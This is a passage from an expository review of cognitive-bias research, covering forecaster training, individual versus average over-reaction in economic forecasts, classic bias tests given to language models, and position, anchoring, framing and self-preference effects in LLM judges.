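|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | .36 to .75 |
| Making small updates rather than large ones | .45 to .49 |
| Consistency of probabilities on a special test | .39 and .50 |
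| Mentioning comparison classes in explanations | .18 and .32 |
| Numeracy, CRT and pattern tests | .09 to .34 |
| Overconfidence on a political knowledge quiz | .14 and .15 |

Past accuracy is usually the best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy. Overconfidence, the most direct test of a bias label, predicts accuracy only weakly, with a correlation of .15 that explains about 2% of the variance. Giving inconsistent probabilities is a better predictor. Gigerenzer asked whether such incoherence harms anyone, and in these results incoherent people at least tend to forecast less accurately, though weak numerical skills could cause both the incoherence and the inaccuracy.

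These studies used different people, questions and scoring, so small differences in the table don't mean much. Correlations also tend to be weaker when the people in a sample have similar ability. Reasoning tests correlated much less with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project than in the data that Merkle and colleagues used, probably in part because most of the project's forecasters were highly educated. A correlation of .67 in a varied group would fall to about .41 in a group whose test scores are half as spread out. A test that identifies weak forecasters in the general public may be far less useful for choosing among experts.

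### What an hour of training changed

If base-rate neglect causes forecasting errors, teaching people to use base rates should reduce them. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested such training in all four years of the tournament. In a course of no more than an hour, forecasters were taught to look for a reference class of similar past cases, for example by checking how often governments in a similar position had fallen. The course also covered averaging estimates, using statistical models, updating on new evidence and avoiding common biases, though its content changed somewhat from year to year.

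The project randomly assigned people to the course or to no training. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were better by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in the four years. That is a worthwhile return on an hour, and the result recurred with new questions each year. (Only people who had attempted more than 30 questions counted, so differences in who dropped out might have affected the comparison a little.)

The probability course may not have worked by curing base-rate neglect. In the first year, another group took a course in scenario thinking, which taught them to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst outcomes. Their scores improved by 11%, about as much as with the probability course. Both courses may have made people think more carefully, which is a simpler explanation than that each corrected a different error and the two errors happened to have reduced accuracy equally. The untrained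 group had no course, so the experiment can't separate the effect of particular lessons from the effect of receiving instruction.

Trained people also updated their forecasts more often. In the third year they made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for the untrained group. The extra updating could statistically account for part of the improvement in the first and third years, but not in the other two.

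Some evidence suggests that comparison classes in particular were useful. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which lesson they had used when explaining a forecast. Their standardised Brier score, which allows for how hard each question was, averaged 0.17 when they ticked comparison classes and 0.37 when they ticked nothing. But forecasters chose when to tick the box, and they may have found similar past cases mainly on subjects they already knew well. The average was 1.04 when they ticked the box for reviewing past mistakes, presumably because people do this after a bad forecast.

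Chang and colleagues say that future research should test the parts of the course separately. One group could learn only about comparison classes while another spends the same time on an unrelated lesson. Researchers could also measure how each person weighed base rates before and after, to check whether the people whose neglect fell most also became more accurate. Even then, a label such as base-rate neglect might describe what the lesson corrected without predicting which people needed the lesson.

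### When individuals over-react and their average under-reacts

A label can also give the wrong sign if it comes from a group's average and someone applies it to individuals. Economists test for over-reaction by comparing a change in a forecast with the error that remains afterwards:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If b is positive, forecasters have revised their forecasts too little. When they raise a forecast, the outcome tends to be higher still. If b is negative, they have revised too much.

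In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko applied this test to the average forecasts of professional economists. For US inflation, b was about 1.2, which indicates strong under-reaction. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer examined individual economists' forecasts in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). For most of the quantities they studied, individuals over-reacted even though the average forecasts under-reacted.

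Both can be true because economists have different information. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, so everyone starts with a forecast of 4%. Each economist then gets a private reading that is equally likely to be two points too high or two points too low.

If inflation will be 6%, half of the economists read 8% and half read 4%. A reading of 8% is possible only if the truth is 6%, so those who see it should forecast 6%. A reading of 4% could come from either rate, so those who see it should stay at 4%. Now suppose that the economists who see 8% get carried away and forecast 6.5%:

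| | After reading 8% | After reading 4% | Average forecast | Change in average | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational economists | 6% | 4% | 5% | +1 | +1 |
| Over-reacting economists | 6.5% | 4% | 5.25% | +1.25 | +0.75 |

The results for a true rate of 2% are the mirror image. For the over-reacting economists, b is −0.2 when calculated from individual forecasts and 0.6 from the average. Everyone who changed their forecast changed it too much, but the average moved too little because half the economists had learned nothing useful. Even if all of them were rational, b would be 1 for the average and 0 for individuals. So under-reaction in the average isn't evidence that any economist is conservative in Edwards's sense.

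In the individual result, random reporting mistakes push b below zero even if nobody over-reacts to news. If an economist accidentally reports a number that is half a point too high, the change in the forecast rises by half a point and the remaining error falls by half a point.

### AI forecasters

Language models also make forecasts, and the forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare bots with professional human forecasters. Researchers can test advice more easily on models than on people, by adding a sentence to the prompt and asking the same questions again. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on four models, then tested longer prompts and added two reasoning models. Most prompts made almost no difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, but telling a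 model to use Bayesian reasoning made its forecasts considerably less accurate.

Advice to follow Bayes' rule may do harm because the rule, though correct, needs likelihood ratios, and a model that has to invent them can easily go wrong. Suppose an event has a base rate of 20% and three news reports each seem to double the odds. Treating the reports as independent raises the probability to 67%. If all three repeat the same announcement, the odds should double only once, which gives 33%. Newer models may also respond differently to the same advice.

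## Language models given the classic bias questions

Researchers have also given the classic bias questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, most of it written by people, so they might have picked up people's errors.

The earliest results looked much like those from people. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3 made the conjunction error on the Linda problem, and Gaurav Suri and colleagues found anchoring and framing effects in GPT-3.5. But in the same year Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave the tempting wrong answers to problems like the bat and ball much less often than earlier models had. In 2024 Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi found that many models' errors didn't resemble people's, and that a model could solve a problem on one run and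 fail it on the next.

In *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, Sun and Kok (2024) added a sentence expressing a user's bias to ordinary test questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models all became less accurate. The experiment measured how far a model goes along with a biased user, not whether the model has that bias. All four models are now several generations old.

### From experiment to test

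A person who has answered one version of a question may remember it when answering the other. A language model can start each conversation afresh, so researchers can give the same model both versions as often as they like.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used 30 management scenarios from a benchmark by Simon Malberg and colleagues. Each scenario has a control version and a treatment version, which adds the supposed trigger, such as an irrelevant number. The model picks one of 7 or 11 numbered options. Kraishan ran each version ten times, because models' answers normally include some randomness, and scored the difference:

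score = direction × (average treatment answer − average control answer) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The direction is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means the model's answers shifted the way the bias predicts people's will. If a model's average answer on an 11-point scale is 5.0 without an anchor and 6.6 after a high one, its score is 1.6 ÷ 10, or 0.16.

That was about the average for anchoring in the seven models Kraishan tested, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. All seven shifted towards the anchor. But the average score for framing was −0.34, and all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people. Every model also shifted in the opposite direction on loss aversion, sunk costs and confirmation bias, though with only five scenarios for each bias these results were not statistically significant.

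Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have made them overcorrect. A scoring error could instead be responsible, since some treatment versions reverse the answer scale and mishandling them would flip the sign of the effect. The framing result needs checking with new scenarios.

### How biased would a guess look?

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. The researchers wrote 220 scenario templates for eight biases, filled in each one 25 ways, and gave each completed scenario to 45 models at five levels of detail, collecting nearly 2.9 million responses. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba.

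These percentages were measured without a control condition, so we can't tell how often a model would give the same answers without any trigger. In one example, people laugh as you enter a room, and you judge whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that guessed at random would look biased two-thirds of the time. With two options, one of them biased, it would look biased half the time. Guessing may therefore account for most of the 57.3%. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) also offers three answers to each question, and a raw count of its biased choices would need the same kind of baseline.

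Some of the "biased" answers may also be correct. One scenario asks whether casually dressed Benjamin, who has tattoos, or formally dressed James is more likely to be a photographer. Knipper and colleagues count "Benjamin" as biased and "it could be either" as unbiased. But if photographers dress like Benjamin even slightly more often than other people do, then by Bayes' rule Benjamin is more likely to be one. This scenario tests representativeness, one of the biases on which the models scored worst.

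Larger models gave fewer biased answers, up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell from 57.3% for the smallest model to 30.6% for the one with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and was still 30.6% at 72 billion. The larger models may have had weaker biases, but they could just as easily have understood the questions better.

More detailed prompts lowered the average rate from 39% to about 35%. The rate for availability fell from 28% to 13%, but the rate for overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances, rose from 33% to 48% at the middle level of detail. Some of the longer prompts also asked for objective and accurate answers, so the prompts differed in more than detail.

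Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, ran every question with and without its trigger on three models from 2024. In scenarios about judgement and decisions, the trigger moved the average answer by 4.3 points out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-72B. All three shifts were downward, so they show that the triggers had some effect, but not that it was the same effect they have on people.

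Two of these models were also in the Knipper study, where they ranked in the opposite order. Llama-3.3-70B gave fewer biased answers than Qwen2.5-72B in that study (26% against 31%), but its answers moved almost three times as far in CogBias. The two studies covered different biases, which may explain the reversal, but neither figure can serve as a general measure of how biased a model is.

Huang and colleagues found that, on opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% for random choice. Random guessing can't explain that difference, though some of the first options may have been popular opinions. Prompts meant to reduce bias made these choices depend much less on position, but made the judgement answers slightly worse.

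### A right answer may be a remembered one

The Linda problem has been in print since the early 1980s, usually with its solution. A model that gets it right may have learned the conjunction rule or just the answer to this problem. Researchers say a test is contaminated when its questions appear in the model's training data.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that makes quick choices between listed options and returns probabilities instead of text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to a classic conjunction problem, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version with the same logic, where it gave the correct answer a probability of only 2% to 3%.

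Those 1,000 responses came from only two questions, so Imperatrice and colleagues added 30 more conjunction tasks. Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses, and its accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the answers. Testing only the famous version would have suggested that Jev never makes the error.

Familiarity with a problem may lead a model to make human-looking errors as well as give correct answers. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points in the original framing problem, as one would expect from people, but lowered it by 11 points in an edited problem. Jev's final choice was nearly always the safe option in both problems.

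Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) separated recall from lack of ability more neatly in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. The answer is no, but it becomes yes in the edited version, which has 15 purple chameleons, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

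Models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easier edited versions. Malek and colleagues then kept the easier logic but changed the story, for example from chameleons to football fans. Every model did better on these versions, so the models were capable of the reasoning, and their earlier errors came at least partly from the resemblance to a famous puzzle.

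Newly written questions avoid the problem. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote 24 base-rate scenarios and gave them to models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In half of the problems, a test detected 90% of cases and gave false alarms for 10% of non-cases. With base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, the correct answers are 8%, 50% and 79%. The models' answers were almost exactly right, and their weight on the base rate in Grether's formula was close to 1, unlike most people's.

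The models can't have memorised these scenarios, though they have seen Bayes' rule. The figures were also laid out clearly. When Jhang put the numbers into a story in a small pilot, the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini gave answers that were off by 11 points on average.

### When the format matters as much as the trigger

Jhang also changed how the models had to answer. In one anchoring task, the model first saw a number that supposedly came from an unrelated random number generator. The model then gave either a single estimate or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. The table shows the results on a version of the anchoring index, where 0 means no effect.

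| Model | One estimate | Five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Qwen3-8B looks 24 times as susceptible to anchoring as gpt-oss-120b with one estimate, but less than twice as susceptible with five. The five-estimate format reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B and increased it in gpt-oss-120b, so no general correction for format would work.

The order of the options can matter more than the supposed trigger. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to choose between a programme that eliminated one risk and another that prevented more harm overall. Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time with the options in one order and 65.6% with them reversed. By contrast, money already spent on a project never changed Jev's choice in 2,000 responses to sunk-cost questions, although it raised the probability Jev gave to investing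 by 5 to 9 points.

A single wording of the control question is therefore not enough. Suppose a researcher rewrites the control question in ten harmless ways, and the average answer typically moves by five points. If the trigger moves it by four points, the effect is no larger than that of rephrasing. If the trigger moves it by 20 points, always in the predicted direction, chance differences in wording are unlikely to explain the shift.

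### Similar answers from a different process

Even a large, consistent effect in a language model may not come from the process that produces it in people. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The models and the people read simplified versions of real criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Some read the incriminating evidence first, and others read it last. Some also gave a rating halfway through.

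The models were GPT-4o from May 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025, with 720 trials each. The table shows changes in the average final rating.

| Change in procedure | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating evidence moved from first to last, one rating | +0.84 | +1.23 | +0.23 |
| Incriminating evidence moved from first to last, two ratings | +1.77 | +1.80 | +0.60 |
| Halfway rating added, incriminating evidence last | +0.39 | +1.27 | +0.33 |
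| Halfway rating added, exonerating evidence last | −0.54 | +0.70 | −0.04 |

GPT-4o matched people almost exactly in the second row, but not in the last two. In people, a halfway rating strengthened the influence of whatever evidence came next, whereas in GPT-4o it raised the final rating in both cases, even when the later evidence favoured the defendant. GPT-5.2 was closer to the human pattern, but its effects were weaker.

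Bessis and colleagues suggest that models may give later evidence more weight because later statements in ordinary writing are often updates or conclusions. They also suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own first rating, but they did not test either idea. The 720 trials reused the same six cases. The models read them in English and the people read them in Polish, so the exact effect sizes could easily differ with other material.

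Instructions to be careful didn't reliably reduce the order effect. Telling the models to reason thoroughly reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points but made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points.

A popular theory attributes biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, so on this theory, more reasoning should mean less bias. Kraishan tested this prediction and found that more reasoning didn't reduce bias in any of the models tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 was just as biased when it wrote several hundred words of reasoning as when it wrote none. This isn't clearly a difference between models and people, since Röseler and colleagues found that time pressure didn't strengthen anchoring in people either.

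Huang and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict, from the internal activity of two of their models, whether the prompt had encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. It was 98% accurate, but the two kinds of prompt used different words, such as "do not reliably predict" in one of them, so the classifier may only have detected the instruction. They got better evidence by changing the internal activity directly, which cut biased answers by 26% to 32%. In Qwen2.5-72B, though, the change aimed at judgement biases also lowered scores on general ability tests by up to 19 points, so it must have affected much more than bias.

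### Newer models

Conjunction errors have become less common since GPT-3. Jhang describes a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of judgements, compared with 58.5% for people. In Jhang's own tests, which used newly written sketches of people, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash on average rated the combination less likely than its less likely part, consistent with the rule. The models did slightly better judging the statements together than in separate conversations, as people do with the Linda problem.

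The results on anchoring are less consistent. In Jhang's experiment, the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved towards random numbers, but the questions had factual answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of them. Kraishan's scenarios asked for estimates that no model could recall, and every model anchored. Kraishan also tested older models, so a fair comparison would ask the newest ones to estimate quantities they can't recall.

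## AI evaluators: which features of the prompt move the verdict

An AI evaluator, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that marks other models' work. It reads a question with one or more answers and gives a verdict. Developers use the verdicts to compare models, select training data and decide whether an answer is good enough to use. Judges are far cheaper than human markers, but if something other than the quality of the answers affects their verdicts, a developer may choose the worse model.

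### Scores, choices and rankings

An AI judge can score a single answer, choose the better of two, or rank several. As in the blackboard experiment, researchers can check the verdict in two ways. They can compare it with the correct one, based on a human expert's mark, for example, or on which of two programs passes its tests. They can also check its consistency by changing only an irrelevant part of the prompt, which shouldn't change the verdict.

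A single score is inconsistent if an answer gets a 3 when the prompt lists the possible marks from 1 to 5, but a 4 when it lists them from 5 to 1. A pairwise choice is inconsistent if a different answer wins when the two are swapped. Pairwise choices can also be circular, like people's preferences, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A ranking avoids this problem, but it is harder to check whether it depends on the order in which the answers appear, because five answers can appear in 120 orders and two answers in only two. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that rankings depended most on order when the judge wrote out the whole list directly.

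### Separating preference from position

Suppose a judge compares answers from two models, A and B. It picks A's answer 80% of the time when that answer comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second.

| Order | A wins | B wins | First slot wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| B first | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 30% | 60% |

A's share is 70% and the first slot's share is 60%. To see why both orders are necessary, let the judge's preference for A add p points to an even 50%, and let the first slot add s points:

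A first: 50 + p + s = 80

A second: 50 + p − s = 60

The solution is p = 20 and s = 10. A researcher who ran only the first order would know that p and s add up to 30, but not the value of either. The result could come entirely from a strong preference for A, or entirely from a bias towards whichever option comes first.

The averages don't show how many verdicts depend on the order. If the judge always gives the same verdict to the same prompt, the winner changes with the order in at least 20% of pairs. It could change in as many as 60%, if 40% of pairs always go to the first slot, 20% always go to the second, and A wins the rest in both orders. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel in the first slot's share, so researchers also report the flip rate, the proportion of pairs whose winner changes when the answers swap places.

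Some flips come from response noise. A judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs without favouring either slot. To separate noise from position bias, researchers also have to run each order more than once.

### Which slot a judge favours

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 AI judges on 22 tasks in more than 150,000 evaluations. They found position effects that chance could not explain and that varied considerably between judges and tasks. Text length had little influence on these effects, but the difference in quality between the two answers had a strong influence.

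The quality gap between two answers can determine whether swapping their order flips the verdict. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a bonus worth half a point of quality. An answer that is two points better wins in either order, but if the gap is only 0.3 points, whichever answer comes first wins. The same judge could flip on almost none of the pairs in one test and most of them in another, so a flip rate depends on the pairs as well as the judge.

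In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 AI judges. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations where people had chosen the better answer, the share of verdicts for the answer shown first differed from 50% by as little as 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and as much as 19.2 (Qwen 3 8B). If Qwen 3 8B compared answers from two equally good models, always in the same order, one model might appear to win by about 69 to 31. Newer and larger models were mostly closer to 50%, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini by only 1.3.

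Norman and colleagues also measured flip rates for 16 of the judges. The median rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench. They were also the most accurate judges on it, so they may have found it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Judges also differ in which slot they favour, which these figures don't show. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) noted that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. The favoured slot can also change for a single model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the first answer won most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, but in a study of news summaries the same model favoured the second slot.

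That study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, with each pair shown in both orders. It also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries. The table shows how often a judge chose the same slot in both orders, and so preferred a different summary each time.

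| Judge | Article first: always slot 1 | Article first: always slot 2 | Article last: always slot 1 | Article last: always slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

Moving the article reversed the favoured slot for three of the four judges. In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b flipped on almost a quarter of the pairs, but the first slot's share was 49.5%, so it would look unbiased on that measure alone. *The Coin Flip Judge?* similarly reports that GPT-4.1-mini had no significant lean overall but a significant position effect on 24 of 29 questions.

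Letting the judge call two summaries equal raised the share of order-dependent verdicts in six of the eight cases. With the article first in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 used this option for only one pair out of 1,200, yet its order-dependent share rose from 53% to 70%, so merely offering the option changed its other choices.

Zarei and colleagues got the most consistent verdicts by combining the "equal" option with a written analysis of separate criteria, such as informativeness and fluency. This cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without either measure. But the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and mostly called the summaries equal both times, so their consistency doesn't show that they could tell which summary was better.

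Position effects also appear when the answers are computer code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave three judges pairs of programming answers, one correct and one incorrect. Two small judges from the same Qwen family favoured opposite positions. When the researchers attached an irrelevant note to one answer, the same note could raise a judge's accuracy on one task and lower it on another. A note that happens to push the judge towards the correct answer raises its measured accuracy without improving its judgement. One of the Qwen models also gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of the inputs, so its accuracy figures cover fewer than half of the cases.

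### Reliable judges that are wrong

Qwen 3 8B had the largest position effect in the study by Norman and colleagues, but it was also the most repeatable judge. When the researchers gave it the same prompts again, its verdicts had a reliability of 0.992. High reliability here means only that response noise is low, since a judge that always chose the first answer would score a perfect 1.

Agreement with human markers can also mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 85% of the MT-Bench pairs, but its kappa was only 0.51. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for lucky guesses:

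kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement that Norman and colleagues cite, about one in three, is too low to explain the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. At that rate, kappa would be 0.77. Chance agreement would have to be about 69% to bring it down to 0.51. Ties are a likelier explanation, since the 85% excludes pairs that the human markers called a tie and kappa probably includes them. If so, much of the gap reflects poor agreement between judges and people about when two answers are equally good.

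Good agreement on one test may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. The researchers switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before they answer, so those models might rank differently in ordinary use.

The effect of length also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict (0.010 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120b). Zarei and colleagues tested four judges, including these two, and found an average correlation of about 0.25. In their study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and 57% after the researchers made the lengths nearly equal. Longer summaries may contain more of the important facts, so the 0.25 may not all be bias. For the same reason, the near-zero correlations that Norman and colleagues found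 are surprising, and may be due more to how they were calculated than to how the judges behave.

### When the prompt contains an earlier score

When a system sends an answer back for revision and leaves the old score in the prompt, that score may anchor the AI judge. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* with 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the researchers told the models that the text was a revision and gave them the attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

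| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | 0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4 points |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. The average change was about −0.05 for code reviews and around −0.3 for each of the other three kinds of text. All 192,000 attempted evaluations used the same 20 texts, so other material could easily give different figures.

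It isn't clear that this is anchoring. All the prior scores were below the pass mark, and if the judges were moving towards the number, a prior score of 5 should have raised their scores. They may just have become stricter after learning that an earlier version had done badly. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no extra lines, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it also gave a prior score. Prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. But on one summary, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. These results are equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.27 for the summary and about zero for the creative writing.

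For the summary, Kapetanovic and colleagues also warned GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score. This removed the part of the effect that most resembles anchoring, since the size of the prior score then made almost no difference. But the average score still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories. Without the warning, seeing a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label.

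A human marker who considered a colleague's earlier mark would be making a reasonable conversational inference. The shifts count as errors here because the scores were random and the developer wanted an independent verdict.

### Rewording the question and relabelling the scale

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 AI judges about the same material in a positive and a negative form, for example whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge answers yes to exactly one of the two. On average over four tasks, GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers 5.7% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 66%, which is worse than guessing. Results for one judge could vary just as much between tasks. Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 71% of the toxicity questions and 4% of the grammar questions.

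A judge can contradict itself by saying yes twice or no twice. Llama models tended towards yes and OpenAI's models towards no, which Hwang and colleagues take as evidence of a systematic bias in each family. But most of these tendencies are very small. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 7.6% of the time, but its share of yes answers was only 0.6 points below 50%, so it must have said no twice in roughly 4.4% of cases and yes twice in 3.2%. Many of these contradictions may be mistakes in handling a negative. Opposite tendencies on different tasks may also have cancelled out, because questions about grammar and toxicity drew more yeses and those about truthfulness and safety drew more noes.

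Hwang and colleagues call this framing bias but note that it differs from the classic effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses. It is closer to some people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested single scores by changing the marking scale while keeping the question the same. Five judges gave marks from 1 to 5. Listing the marks in another order, or replacing the numerals with letters or Roman numerals, changed between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's marks, depending on the dataset and the change. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the range was 28% to 46%. Some of these marks might have changed even if the researchers had rerun the same prompt, since judges can vary slightly even on the setting meant to remove randomness.

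Changing the marking scale can bring an AI evaluator's marks closer to the reference marks, which came from people or from GPT-4.1. Putting the scale in random order raised GPT-4o's correlation with human marks from .57 to .59 on one dataset. Replacing numerals with letters brought DeepSeek-V3's marks closer to the reference marks on all four datasets, but GPT-4o's on only one.

In most cases, adding an example answer with full marks changed more scores than any other alteration, and it produced some of the best agreement with people. When the example had a mark between 1 and 4, three of the judges tended to give other answers marks close to it. This resembles anchoring more than the response to prior scores did, although a judge can also legitimately use an example to learn what a mark means.

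### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is harder to measure than a position effect, because the judge's own answer may be the better one. If a model picks its own answers in 70% of comparisons and independent experts prefer those answers just as often, there is no sign of bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) could not determine whether its judges had this bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to solve this by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality.

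Even when we know which answer is better, a judge can appear to favor its own answers without being biased toward them. A judge usually gives a bad answer to a question that is hard for it. When it later judges answers to that question, it may be uncertain and choose almost at random. It will then often choose its own bad answer, but it would choose another model's bad answer just as often.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average of 37.6% of the vote to its own inferior answers and about 32.7% to other models' inferior answers, so self-preference accounts for at most 4.9 points.

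Over 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference also showed up when judges were marking other models' answers. The remaining 10% is an average of very different results:

| Judge and task | Inferior answers | Vote for its own | Excess over other models' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 58 | 65% | +23 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 50 | 21% | −4 points |
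| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 50 | 62% | +19 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 45 | 26% | +10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reading comprehension | 2,341 | 34% | −8 points |
| GPT-3.5, news summaries | 114 | 47% | −22 points |

A few judges seem to favour their own work on some tasks, and others seem to favour other models' work. But the second finding is not good evidence that those judges are biased against their own work. Roytburg and colleagues checked that both inferior answers lost to the same rival answer, but one could still have been much worse than the other. GPT-3.5 may have preferred other models' summaries because they were better. Several of the largest results showing self-preference also depend on about 50 answers.

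*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality in another way, by comparing how different judges rank the same answer to a medical question. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Better answers can't explain this gap, but repeated errors could. A model that wrongly rates a treatment as effective will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging, even if it doesn't recognise the answer as its own. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, which is some evidence that they weren't favouring answers because their own name was attached. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, which had written some of the summaries it judged.

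### Two ways to predict a judge's errors

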